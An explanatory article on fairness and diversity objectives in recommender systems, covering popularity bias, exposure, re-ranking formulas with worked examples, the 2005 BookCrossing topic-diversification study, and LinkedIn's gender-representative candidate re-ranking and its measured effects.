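# Fairness and diversity goals in recommender systems, and users who expect purely personalised results

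## How recommenders rank, and why designers add goals besides accuracy

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually based on records of past behaviour. Shops use them to suggest products, streaming services to suggest songs and films, news sites to choose front-page stories, and job platforms to match candidates with vacancies. The usual measure of their quality is accuracy, or how well the recommended items match what the user chooses or rates highly. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix ran a public competition that offered a million dollars to a team whose predictions of film ratings were 10% more accurate than the company's own.

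Designers also build in beyond-accuracy objectives, such as a more varied list or a fairer share of attention for the artists, sellers and job candidates whose items the system ranks. Many users do not know this and assume they are looking at a purely personalised result, a list ordered only by the system's predictions of what they prefer.

### From past behaviour to a ranked list

Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, describes the basic task in three steps. The system predicts a relevance score for each item, sorts the items by score, and shows the user the top of the list. "Relevance" here means only the system's estimate of how well an item suits the user.

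Recommenders learn users' preferences from feedback. Some feedback is explicit, such as a star rating or a "like", but much more is implicit, such as a click or a purchase, from which the system infers a preference the user never stated. The most common way to turn feedback into predictions is collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again. Suppose Ana and Ben have bought nine of the same novels, and Ben has since bought a tenth. A simple collaborative filter gives the tenth novel a high score for Ana, even without any information about its plot or author. A more elaborate version, matrix factorisation, assigns every user and every item a short row of numbers. It adjusts those numbers until multiplying a user's row with an item's row reproduces the recorded ratings, then uses the same multiplication to score items the user has never rated. In both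 versions, much of the information used to predict Ana's preferences comes from other people.

To test accuracy, researchers hide part of the log, train the system on the rest, and check its recommendations against the hidden part. If the system shows ten items and four of them are among the user's hidden purchases, its precision is 0.4. Other measures weight correct recommendations more heavily when they appear near the top of the list.

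The method has known weaknesses. A random split lets the system learn from purchases made after the ones it has to predict, so some researchers prefer one cut-off date for all users. A harder problem, as Rampisela explains, is that logs are incomplete. If the system recommends a novel that Ana would have loved but never came across, the test counts it as a miss. Items that few people have seen therefore have few chances to count as hits, and the test favours familiar ones. In *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) point out that because precision is averaged over users, a system can score well by pleasing the majority with popular items and neglecting everyone else.

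### Users, providers and the platform

A ranked list affects more people than the one who reads it. Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, distinguishes the users who receive recommendations, the providers of the recommended items, and the platform that runs the system and gains from successful matches. Fairness can be an issue for users, providers, or both.

Burke's main example is a job site. Fairness to users might require that men and women with similar qualifications see jobs of similar rank and salary. An accuracy-driven system can fail this test even without data on users' sex. If men click more optimistically on highly paid posts, the system learns to show those posts to the kind of user who clicks on them. An operator who wants equal treatment must go beyond what Burke calls "a purely personalization-oriented approach" and control for salary directly.

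Provider fairness means distributing recommendations fairly among providers, by a stated standard. On the job site, it might mean that vacancies at minority-owned businesses reach the best candidates as often as vacancies elsewhere. On the craft marketplace Etsy, it might mean that new sellers get a reasonable share of recommendations, even though they have had fewer shoppers than established sellers. Providers cannot ask to be recommended, so they have to wait until a suitable user arrives, which may happen rarely for a small employer.

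A diverse list does not guarantee fairness to providers. A system that shows everybody the same ten varied items gives each user a diverse list but excludes every other provider in the catalogue. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) distinguishes the two goals by their purpose. In that paper's account, diversity still serves the user, who gains little from a second near-identical result, while fairness to the ranked items also takes other people's interests into account. A designer can therefore defend variety to a user as better service, but the case for provider fairness has to rest at least partly on the providers' interests.

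### Exposure and the pull of popularity

Providers compete for exposure, the attention an item is expected to get from its position in the lists users see. Attention drops quickly down a list. A standard approximation gives position *j* an exposure of 1/log₂(1 + *j*), so the first position gets 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the sixth 0.36.

Singh and Joachims use this curve to show how a trivial difference in relevance can become a large difference in opportunity. In their example, six software engineers apply for jobs through a ranking site. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of employers find the applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts all the men above all the women. The average gap in relevance is only 0.03, but the women receive 30% less exposure according to Singh and Joachims,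 or about 45% less when calculated from the curve they state. A footnote adds that the relevance gap could arise merely because 3% of employers are biased. The ranking would still be accurate in the ordinary sense, because the site would have predicted employers' preferences correctly.

Popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular, has a similar effect across a whole catalogue. Some items would be more popular than others even without a recommender, since some products are better or cheaper and some songs have wider appeal. But a recommender also learns from choices that its own recommendations influenced. Popular items have the most data, so the system recommends them often. Users see them at the top of the list and choose some of them. When the system is retrained on those choices, the popular items have an even larger share of the data.

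*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for how accepted recommendations raise the average popularity of the items in a recommender's log. If the log holds *D* interactions, users accept *K* recommendations, and the recommended items are on average *θ* more popular than those in the log, the log's average popularity rises by *Kθ*/(*D* + *K*). With 1,000 recorded purchases, 100 accepted recommendations and a *θ* of 20, the rise is about 1.8, and the next round starts from the higher average. The derivation assumes that the recommended items are more popular than the logged ones in every round, which is more or less what it needs to show, so the evidence has to come from the paper's simulation. Mansoury and colleagues ran three algorithms for 20 rounds on about a million ratings of 3,706 films. The average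 popularity of the recommended films rose under all three. The recorded tastes of women, who made up 1,709 of the 6,040 users, also drifted further from their starting point than those of men.

The simulated users in that experiment picked films only from the lists they were given. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated customers who follow the recommender with a set probability and otherwise choose for themselves, partly from items they have bought before. The researchers ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months, using real purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music site Last.fm.

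On the Amazon data, heavier reliance on recommendations generally concentrated demand. Under one algorithm, the Gini index, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a single item accounts for all sales, rose from 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with complete reliance. When users took 80% of their choices from the same algorithm instead of 20%, sales of coffee, the best-selling item, rose by 36%, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. The music data showed a much milder shift, and one simple algorithm even brought new listeners to niche artists. In both settings, individual users' consumption also grew less diverse over time, but it did so in much the same way whatever the degree of reliance, so the recommender may not be the cause.

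Evidence from real customers is scarcer. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a large field test by Lee and Hosanagar on a North American retailer's site. The recommender raised sales of niche items, but it raised sales of popular items more, and the overall diversity of sales fell.

Recommending popular items is not unfair in itself. A new user the system knows nothing about is probably well served by what most people like. Researchers also disagree about what popularity bias is, as *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) points out. Some measure how popular the recommended items are in absolute terms, some how unevenly a system spreads its recommendations over the catalogue, and some whether a user receives more popular items than that user has chosen in the past. By the third measure, a listener who plays only chart hits and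 is recommended only chart hits gets a list with no popularity bias, though a system full of such lists may leave most artists without an audience.

### Reasons for a second goal

One reason to look beyond accuracy is that a list of items users already know does little to help them discover new ones. Klimashevskaia and colleagues think that people who keep getting such lists may lose trust in the service and leave.

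Recommendations affect providers' income. Schirmer and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Music, note that creators usually earn according to how much people consume their work, so an artist whom the system does not recommend loses money as well as listeners. The loss is greater for female artists, who are already under-represented.

Recommenders matter to society because they help determine which voices and which parts of a culture people see. On social media, false or inflammatory posts may also attract a lot of engagement, and a system that uses engagement to measure quality may then spread them further.

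The platform also has its own interests. It needs providers to stay, it may have to comply with anti-discrimination law, and it gains little by recommending what a customer would have bought anyway. But its interests can also work against fairness and diversity, because popularity bias is profitable where the best-sellers have the highest margins. Burke says the system should ultimately maximise the owner's benefit, counting any outcome the owner values. Those outcomes may include both fairness and the owner's share of each sale.

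Researchers know less about how often these harms occur in practice than the literature suggests. Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found that most assume that focusing on popular items is a problem in every application. Very few tested this assumption with users.

### Re-ranking, with an example

A designer who wants to add a goal can change the training data, change what the system optimises during training, or leave the trained system alone and reorder its output. The last option, re-ranking, has the practical advantage that it works on top of almost any recommender without retraining. Its simplest general form is a weighted sum:

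score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × bonus

The bonus represents the second goal, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much that goal counts. At λ = 0, the recommender ranks items by relevance alone.

Suppose a shop has five candidate items and room to show three. Items D and E come from under-exposed providers and receive a bonus of 1; the others receive none. The designer sets λ at 0.1.

| Item | Relevance | Bonus | Score | Old rank | New rank |
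|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.810 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.88 | 0 | 0.792 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.85 | 0 | 0.765 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 0.80 | 1 | 0.820 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 0.78 | 1 | 0.802 | 5 | 3 |

The user used to see A, B, C and now sees D, A, E. The total relevance of the three visible items falls by about 6%, from 2.63 to 2.48. Exposure changes much more. On the curve given above, the three positions have a total exposure of 2.13, and the amount going to D and E rises from 0 to 1.5, or 70% of the total. As with the six engineers, this happens because the relevance scores are close together, while positions on the list differ greatly in exposure.

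Small changes in λ matter for the same reason. At 0.05, only D would have entered the top three, behind A and B, while at 0.2, D and E would have taken the first two places. The designer can't determine from the formula which of these rankings is right.

The 6% is a loss in *predicted* relevance, and the prediction for an item that few people have seen is based on little data. The user's actual loss could be larger, or there could be none.

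The bonus can take many forms. For diversity, the bonus for a crime novel might shrink with each one already on the list. For calibration, it rewards a list whose mix of genres matches the mix in the user's history. A flat bonus like the one in the table is limited as a tool for provider fairness, because it helps the under-exposed items that already score well and guarantees nothing to any particular provider. Burke therefore suggests an internal auction, in which providers bid for places with artificial money and the protected group receives half of the budget. If ten protected providers and ninety others shared 1,000 credits, each protected provider would have 50 and each of the others between five and six.

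### What the user cannot see

In the example, the user sees D, A and E, perhaps under a heading such as "Recommended for you", but not the scores, the bonus or λ. If she expects a purely personalised result, she will assume that D is the system's best guess at her taste, when the best guess is actually A. If D disappoints her, she may decide that the recommender is bad at predicting her taste, even though it predicted that she would prefer A. If she buys D partly because it was at the top, the log records the purchase but not the reason, and the next round of training uses the purchase as evidence of what she likes.

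The unadjusted list was not purely personal either. A, B and C ranked where they did partly because of other customers' behaviour and the advantage that popular items have. For a user with unusual tastes, a bonus for obscure items might even bring the list closer to what she wants. This is a good reason not to treat the accuracy-based order as a neutral baseline, but a weaker excuse for not telling users about the bonus. Better data would reduce the errors that popularity bias causes in estimating a user's taste. A bonus for under-exposed providers would still move D above A even if every estimate were perfect, because it is meant to benefit the providers. A user might accept or even welcome that purpose, but only if she knows about it.

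Telling her is harder than it looks because "fair to providers" has no single meaning. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, find several principles in use, and these lead to different judgements even in the five-item example. Under one principle, exposure should be proportional to merit, such as relevance or catalogue size. The new list is then unfair to the provider of B, whose item has a relevance of 0.88 but now gets no exposure. Under another, exposure should be equal between groups. Before re-ranking, A, B and C had an average exposure of 0.71 and D and E had zero; afterwards the averages are 0.21 and 0.75, so the gap is somewhat smaller but now favours D and E. Max-min fairness depends only on the exposure of the worst-off provider, which is zero in both lists. Real systems add up exposure over many users, which may even out some of these differences,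 but someone still has to choose the principle.

Fairness measures embody similar choices. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) lists several for individual items. One is the share of the catalogue that the system recommends at least once, and another is the Gini index. If one of four items receives 97 recommendations and the others receive one each, the first measure gives a perfect score because every item has appeared. The Gini index is 0.72, close to 0.75, the worst possible value for four items. Other measures in the paper compare each item's exposure with its relevance, or test whether an item would gain by swapping its exposure with another's.

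Li and colleagues show that such choices can determine which method scores best. They compared eight fairness methods on three data sets, tuning each to keep roughly 90% of the original system's accuracy, and scored them with an inequality index whose weighting can be adjusted. One test used beer reviews, with breweries as the providers, and one of the two underlying recommenders. When the index gave most weight to neglected breweries, a re-ranking method named FairRec scored 0.89 and a rival, ElasticRank, scored 1.22, with lower scores being fairer. When the index gave most weight to breweries with a great deal of exposure, the order reversed, with FairRec scoring 1.95 and ElasticRank 1.56. Each method's recommendations were the same in both comparisons. A platform could therefore truthfully call either method fairer, depending on whether it cares more about neglected breweries or heavily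 exposed ones.

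## The 2005 experiment that made book recommendations more varied

Variety counts as better service only if it benefits users. In *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005) tested whether it does in a study of more than 2,100 members of BookCrossing, a book-swapping website.

The researchers had noticed that accurate lists could be monotonous. An Amazon customer who had bought many of Hermann Hesse's books might get five recommendations, all by Hesse. Each is a good guess on its own, but a reader who also likes historical novels and travel writing gets no suggestions of either. One of the paper's authors received only books by Robert Heinlein, and another only books by Tolkien. Ziegler and colleagues compare the effect to drinking several glasses of a favourite drink, each worth a little less than the one before.

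They suspected that item-based collaborative filters were especially prone to this. A user-based filter compares people, as in the example of Ana and Ben, while an item-based filter compares books. It treats two books as similar if people who rate one also tend to rate the other, and give both similar ratings. It then recommends the books most similar to those the user already has. Amazon's recommender was item-based at the time.

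### Measuring how alike the books are

To measure monotony, the paper introduced intra-list similarity, the sum of the similarities between all pairs of items in a list. A higher total means a less diverse list. If a list contains three Hesse novels and each pair has a similarity of 0.9, the total is 2.7. Replacing one novel with a travel book that has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the other two lowers the total to 1.1. Researchers now more often report the average per pair, which here is 0.9 before the swap and 0.37 after it. The order of the books does not affect the result.

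The measure works with any definition of similarity. Ziegler and colleagues used Amazon's subject classification, a tree of 13,525 topics, and counted two books as similar if Amazon had filed them under the same or related topics. The tree sorted authors within a genre by initial, so two science fiction novels could be rated more similar just because their authors' surnames began with the same letter. The researchers thought this had little effect on the results.

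### How the algorithm picks each book

Topic diversification is a form of re-ranking. It starts with the 50 books that the ordinary recommender ranks highest for a user and builds a list of ten from them. The top book keeps its place. For each later place, the algorithm measures how similar every remaining candidate is to the books already on the new list, and ranks the candidates so that the least similar one comes first. It then merges this dissimilarity rank with the book's original relevance rank:

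merged rank = (1 − Θ) × relevance rank + Θ × dissimilarity rank

The algorithm gives the place to the book with the lowest merged rank, then repeats the comparison for the next place. The diversification factor, Θ, sets how much dissimilarity counts, just as λ set how much the bonus counted in the shop example.

Suppose a Hesse novel is in first place and two of the candidates for second place are another Hesse novel and a travel book.

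| Candidate | Relevance rank | Dissimilarity rank | Merged rank, Θ = 0.1 | Merged rank, Θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse novel | 2 | 40 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| Travel book | 12 | 5 | 11.3 | 9.9 |

The Hesse novel stays ahead when Θ is 0.1, but the travel book overtakes it when Θ is 0.3. Once the travel book is on the list, other travel books lose some of their advantage because the next candidates are compared with it too.

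Unlike the shop's weighted sum, this formula uses ranks rather than scores, so it ignores the size of the gaps in predicted relevance between books. A travel book in twelfth place gets the same treatment whether its predicted relevance is just below the Hesse novel's or far below it.

### The loss of accuracy

The researchers spent four weeks collecting BookCrossing's ratings, then removed rarely mentioned books, books without topic data and members with fewer than five ratings. That left 361,349 ratings of 6,708 books by 10,339 members. They ran the usual accuracy test on both filters, hiding a quarter of each member's books at a time, with values of Θ from 0 to 0.9.

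Accuracy was low even without diversification, with about 3.7% of the recommended books among the hidden ones, or roughly one hit in every three lists. Diversification lowered it further under both filters, especially the item-based one, and most of the drop came between Θ = 0.2 and Θ = 0.4. Intra-list similarity also fell, as intended. Up to Θ = 0.4, though, the algorithm replaced at most three of the ten books on average.

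By the usual standard of the time, then, the method made the recommender worse.

### What readers thought of the lists

Ziegler and colleagues invited all eligible members to take the survey, and 2,125 completed it within three weeks. Each saw one list of ten books based on their own ratings. The lists came in twelve types, combining the two filters with six levels of diversification (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), with about 177 readers per type. Readers rated their interest in each book, then rated on five-point scales how broad a range of their interests the list covered and how good it was overall. The researchers mixed these questions with less important ones to hide from readers that variety was one of the goals.

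Ratings of individual books fell as diversification rose, in line with the accuracy test. With the item-based filter, satisfaction with the whole list rose to a peak at Θ = 0.4 and then declined, and at 0.9 it was lower than with no diversification. With the user-based filter, it hardly changed. Without diversification, the item-based lists were slightly less popular than the user-based ones, but with Θ at 0.3 or 0.4 they were more popular.

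The effect was modest. The average satisfaction scores all lay between 3.0 and 3.6, and the rise and fall was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the 5% the researchers generally used elsewhere.

Readers' sense of variety also only partly matched the variety the algorithm added. Under the user-based filter, the range of interests they perceived grew steadily with Θ. Under the item-based filter, it jumped to about 3.2 out of 5 at Θ = 0.3 and then barely rose, although intra-list similarity kept falling. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that people stop noticing additional variety beyond some point. They also suggest that readers who find nothing they like in a list rate its range low too.

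That second possibility complicates the paper's main statistical argument. In a regression, the average rating of the books and the perceived range each helped to predict overall satisfaction, and together they accounted for about 30% of its variation. The researchers conclude that a list has value beyond the sum of its items. They may well be right, but each reader answered all the questions within a few minutes, and someone pleased with a list is likely to rate it highly on every question. The comparison between the twelve types is better evidence, because readers did not choose which type they saw.

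### A second goal or a better model of the user

*Being accurate is not enough* (2006), by John Riedl and two co-authors of the 2005 paper, Sean McNee and Joseph Konstan, argued more broadly that the field's narrow focus on accuracy had been misguided and even harmful, because the recommendations that do best on the standard metrics are sometimes not the most useful ones. In an example from the 2005 paper, a grocer's recommender that suggests bananas to every customer is often right, since almost everyone buys bananas, but helps almost nobody. McNee, Riedl and Konstan called their arguments informal. They wanted researchers to evaluate recommenders from the user's side, roughly as the BookCrossing survey had done.

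If users do prefer varied lists, however, variety may be part of what they want that the accuracy metric failed to measure, rather than a second goal. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) supports this view with a mathematical model in which people look through a list and use only the best one or few items. A system that maximises the expected value of those items will often recommend a varied list, while one that adds up the value of every item, as common accuracy metrics do, will recommend a less varied one.

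Suppose, for example, that a reader wants one book for the weekend. The system estimates a 60% chance that she wants a crime novel and a 40% chance that she wants a travel book, and it can recommend two books. Assume that any book of the right kind will suit her. If it recommends two crime novels, the expected precision, or share of recommendations that suit her, is 0.6, but there is a 40% chance that neither does. If it recommends one of each, precision falls to 0.5, but she is certain to find a book that suits her. The lower precision doesn't hurt her because she wants only one book.

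Ziegler's results fit this account fairly well. A good model of the reader would add variety only up to a point, and satisfaction did peak and then decline. With the user-based filter, diversification made the lists seem broader but didn't make readers any happier with them. This suggests that diversification worked with the item-based filter because it fixed a particular fault, the run of near-identical books. Its success there is weaker evidence that readers want more variety from every recommender.

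The algorithm is a crude model of the reader, though. It rewards a book for being unlike the others on the list, whether or not this particular reader wants variety, and it applies the same Θ to everyone. Ziegler and colleagues saw the problem and proposed letting users set the level themselves, or learning it from their behaviour. A reader who expects purely personalised results would then have little reason to object, because the level of variety would reflect her own preferences. If everyone gets the same level, the order also depends on the designer's opinion of what readers in general like, which may be right on average but wrong for her. A news site that adds variety for the sake of public debate needs a different justification.

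### Whether people notice computed diversity

The argument that variety serves users assumes that they perceive what the metric measures. In *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues had the same users compare several algorithms and found that satisfaction rose with perceived diversity and fell with novelty, meaning how unfamiliar the recommendations were. Satisfaction also predicted which algorithm's list a user chose. But many studies of diversification report only low intra-list similarity, which is not the same as perceived diversity.

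Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022), in *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations*, tested the connection directly. They ran four studies, two on films and two on recipes, with 531 online workers who had passed attention checks. Each participant saw three lists of seven items and, among other things, rated the diversity of each list on a five-point scale. In one study of each pair, the metric compared items using the rows of numbers that matrix factorisation had learnt from users' ratings. In the other, it compared the films' genres, or the recipes' ingredients and cooking directions. The table gives the average diversity ratings for the lists that were most varied, intermediate and least varied according to the metric.

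| Basis of the metric | Participants | Most varied | Intermediate | Least varied | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, user ratings | 223 | 4.05 | 4.12 | 3.17 | Yes |
| Recipes, user ratings | 195 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 | No |
| Films, genres | 55 | 4.09 | 4.11 | 3.82 | No |
| Recipes, ingredients and directions | 58 | 4.02 | 4.03 | 3.46 | Yes |

The metric matched people's perceptions in two of the four studies, and the method that worked for films failed for recipes. Even where it worked, participants did not distinguish the most varied list from the intermediate one. They easily recognised extreme cases, such as a list made up entirely of Batman films, which scored 2.37. It is surprising that genres failed, because participants named genre more often than anything else when asked how they judged films. The small sample may partly explain this, as that study had only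 55 participants and the ratings did lean in the expected direction.

The participants also rated how confident they were that they would like the film they had picked. The Batman list scored 4.15 and the most varied list 4.18, which is practically the same. So people noticed the difference in variety but did not expect to enjoy their choice any more. This is compatible with the BookCrossing result, because Jesse and colleagues did not tailor their lists to the participants, who needed to find only one acceptable film.

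Results for music are similarly mixed. For *Perceptions of Diversity in Electronic Music* (2021), researchers played people two sets of tracks and asked which was more diverse. Computed measures partly agreed with the listeners, and did best when the listeners largely agreed with each other. According to Jesse and colleagues, the match was particularly good for people aged 18 to 35 from Western, educated societies, which is a reason for caution in using such a metric for everyone else.

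Presentation also affects how varied recommendations seem. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, describes an eye-tracking study in which a more organised layout made recommendations seem more diverse. It also reports research in which people noticed different levels of diversity, but explanations seemed advisable to help them see how a varied list related to their own preferences. A reader who doesn't know why a travel book is among her novels may think it's a mistake.

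### How much novelty users tolerate

The decline in satisfaction at high values of Θ suggests that there is a limit to how much variety people want. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) call the point at which more unfamiliar or varied content no longer benefits a user "exploration saturation" in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*. Formally, a user is saturated when the derivative of expected utility *U* with respect to the level of exploration *E* is zero or negative. The paper's main finding is that users with short histories reach this point earlier. If so, a platform that pushes equally hard for novelty or fairness with everyone would burden its newer users more.

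The evidence comes entirely from logs. Ayiku and colleagues used the film ratings that Mansoury and colleagues had used in their simulation, along with about 19 million listening records from 1,000 users of Last.fm. They trained four standard recommenders, from a plain list of the most popular items to a neural network, and had each produce lists for the users in the logs. They measured exploration mainly by how evenly a list was spread over categories of content, and utility mainly by whether the list included the item the user went on to choose. They sorted the recommendations from low to high exploration and looked for the step at which utility stopped rising.

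On the music data, utility fell steadily with matrix factorisation as exploration increased, but with the neural network it rose at first and then levelled off. The curves for the film data were flatter. The researchers defined each user's saturation point as the first step that brought no improvement. For film users with short histories, these points were concentrated at the early steps, while for those with long histories they were more spread out.

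None of these users saw the lists, so the study could not observe anyone growing tired of novelty. It measured utility by accuracy, which Ziegler's experiment had already shown can fall while satisfaction rises. The result for users with short histories may also be an artefact of the method. The system has few chances to score a hit for a user with few records. If the lists at the two lowest levels of exploration both miss, utility has not risen between them, and the method immediately counts the user as saturated. The researchers also did not apply any fairness or novelty setting. The differences in exploration came from the ordinary behaviour of the four recommenders, so the conclusion about fairness measures is an extrapolation.

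It is still plausible that newcomers tolerate less novelty, and Ekstrand and colleagues found from people's own answers that unfamiliar items lower satisfaction. But the weekend reader's case is a reason to show new users more variety. Mixing the two kinds of book raised her chance of finding something by 40 percentage points because the system's prediction of her mood was so uncertain. If the system had predicted with 95% certainty that she wanted a crime novel, the gain would have been only five points, and predictions are least certain for new users. Designers can accommodate both considerations if they treat variety and unfamiliarity separately. For example, a newcomer's list can cover several possible tastes with a well-known crime novel, a well-known travel book and a well-known history, without including anything obscure.

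## Gender-representative candidate ranking at LinkedIn

On a job platform the ranked items are people, and a low place on the list can make them miss out on work. LinkedIn, the professional networking site, sells employers a tool called Recruiter, which searches its members by criteria such as skill, job title and location and returns a ranked list of candidates. The recruiter is the user and the candidates are the providers. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, cite a company figure of seven hires a minute through the platform, or about 3.7 million a year.

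In 2018 LinkedIn began re-ranking these lists so that the gender mix near the top followed the mix among all candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) described the method and a large live test of it in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. All three worked at LinkedIn, so the results are the company's own. LinkedIn has since changed how it classifies this kind of intervention, and the 2025 audit by Behzad and colleagues found lists that did not match the 2018 results.

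### Reasons to intervene

As on Burke's job site, differences in how men and women behave can skew a candidate search that never uses gender. According to Behzad and colleagues, LinkedIn's relevance score combines estimates of how well a person fits the search and how likely they are to reply. Men tend to list a skill after reaching a lower level of proficiency than women do, and they often engage more aggressively with recruiters (MIT Technology Review, 2021), but neither habit makes them better at the job.

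One moral reason to correct the list is that equally qualified people should get equal opportunities. Another reason would apply even if every score were right. Women may be scarce in an occupation because of past barriers to entry, and a system that reproduces the present workforce helps keep them scarce. The two reasons can call for different remedies, and LinkedIn later separated them.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers and employment agencies to discriminate by sex. It covers deliberate unequal treatment, which could include moving candidates in a ranking because of their gender. It also covers neutral-looking practices that disproportionately exclude one sex without a business need, which could include a ranking that places women far down the list. Behzad and colleagues call it uncertain how hiring law applies to digital systems, and point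 to a lawsuit against Workday, a maker of hiring software, that was still under way when they wrote.

### Filling the list place by place

The method needs a target share for each gender. If 40% of the people who match a search are women, the target for women is 0.4. At every place *k* in the list, the number of women so far must then lie between two limits:

⌊0.4 × *k*⌋ ≤ women in the top *k* ≤ ⌈0.4 × *k*⌉

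The left-hand brackets round down and the right-hand ones round up. Men have the same kind of limits around 0.6 × *k*.

LinkedIn's algorithm fills the list from the top. At each place, it checks whether either gender is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate of any gender that has not reached its maximum. This method is called greedy because it makes the best choice for the current place and never revises earlier choices. An earlier algorithm, FA\*IR, works in a similar way but protects only one group.

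Suppose the top eight men matching a search score 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84, and the top four women score 0.89, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.80. The table shows the top ten candidates before and after re-ranking.

| Place | Women allowed so far | By score alone | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0–1 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | 1–2 | Man, 0.91 | Woman, 0.89 |
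| 4 | 1–2 | Man, 0.90 | Man, 0.91 |
| 5 | 2 | Woman, 0.89 | Woman, 0.83 |
| 6 | 2–3 | Man, 0.88 | Man, 0.90 |
| 7 | 2–3 | Man, 0.86 | Man, 0.88 |
| 8 | 3–4 | Man, 0.85 | Woman, 0.82 |
| 9 | 3–4 | Man, 0.84 | Man, 0.86 |
| 10 | 4 | Woman, 0.83 | Woman, 0.80 |

The minimum for women takes effect at places 3, 5, 8 and 10. At every other place, the next man has a higher score than the next woman and there is still room for him. The men who scored 0.85 and 0.84 drop out of the top ten, and the total score falls by less than 1%.

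The rule applies to both genders. If women had held the two highest scores, the second woman would have been ranked third, because the rule requires at least one man in the first two places.

It equalises head counts, though, not exposure. On the attention curve used for the six engineers, the women's share of exposure in this example rises from 15% to 33%, still short of 40%, because the algorithm rounds down the number of women required by each place. If 20% of the pool are women, the algorithm need not show one before fifth place. If 4% are, it need not show one before 25th, the last place on Recruiter's first page.

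The greedy method can also fail if two groups are due the same place. This cannot happen with two genders, because both would have to hold less than their exact share of the places already filled, and those shares add up to all of the filled places. Geyik and colleagues prove that it cannot happen with three groups either, but the guarantee does not hold for four or more, which can result from combining gender with age. They also designed versions that look ahead or revise earlier choices. LinkedIn chose the greedy one because it was simple and, in simulations, kept scores near the top of the ranking higher than the other fair versions did.

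### The live test

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn tested re-ranking on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, showing re-ranked lists to a random half and lists in score order to the rest. A search counted as representative if neither gender fell below its minimum at any position in the list. With re-ranking, 95% of searches were representative, compared with 33% when lists were ordered by score alone.

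Geyik and colleagues also measured skew, the natural logarithm of a gender's actual share divided by its target share. For the worse-represented gender in the top 100, average skew rose from −0.259 to −0.011, which corresponds to a rise from about 77% of its target share to about 99%.

The algorithm enforces the rule that the first measure checks, so these improvements are not very surprising. The business results were harder to predict. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted each changed by no more than about 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the method to all Recruiter users worldwide.

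But Geyik and colleagues do not report whether women received more of those messages, or more jobs. If recruiters had skipped the women the new ranking moved up and written to the same men as before, now ranked lower, the totals would have been the same.

### Whether a fairer list changes who gets chosen

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) studied this missing step on a simulated hiring site in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* They paid 1,079 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks, to act as employers. They took the candidates from TaskRabbit, where people hire help for odd jobs, and renamed them. They deliberately picked three sets of ten, each with seven men and three women, in which the women mostly ranked in the bottom half.

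Each participant saw all three sets of candidates, one for each job, and chose four candidates per job in order of preference. Women made up 30% of the candidates. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, some a random order, and some an order that the researchers attributed to LinkedIn's algorithm. The target for that last order was 42% women, the share on TaskRabbit. The table gives the percentage of women among the participants' choices.

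| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | Random | Re-ranked | All four: TaskRabbit | Random | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving help | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

Re-ranking had a large effect on first choices but a small one on all four choices combined, so it would matter most to an employer with a single vacancy. A random order achieved a good part of the gain, which suggests that much of the benefit came from removing an order that had ranked women low.

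The effect of re-ranking also depended on the candidates' records. In one set, almost nobody had completed any tasks, and the men and women had similar records. Re-ranking that set raised women's share of the four choices for moving help from 11.9% to 21.6%. In another set, the men had far more experience, and the share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In the third, the women's records were at least as good as the men's, and participants already gave women more than 40% of the choices in every job. Re-ranking added little there, and the women's share fell slightly for event staffing.

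Sühr and colleagues conclude that re-ranking works less well where employers have a persistent gender preference, as they did for moving help. In the table, women's share of first choices rose most for that job, but most of the rise came from the set with the strong women. In the other two sets, women still received only 12.3% and 8.5% of first choices after re-ranking.

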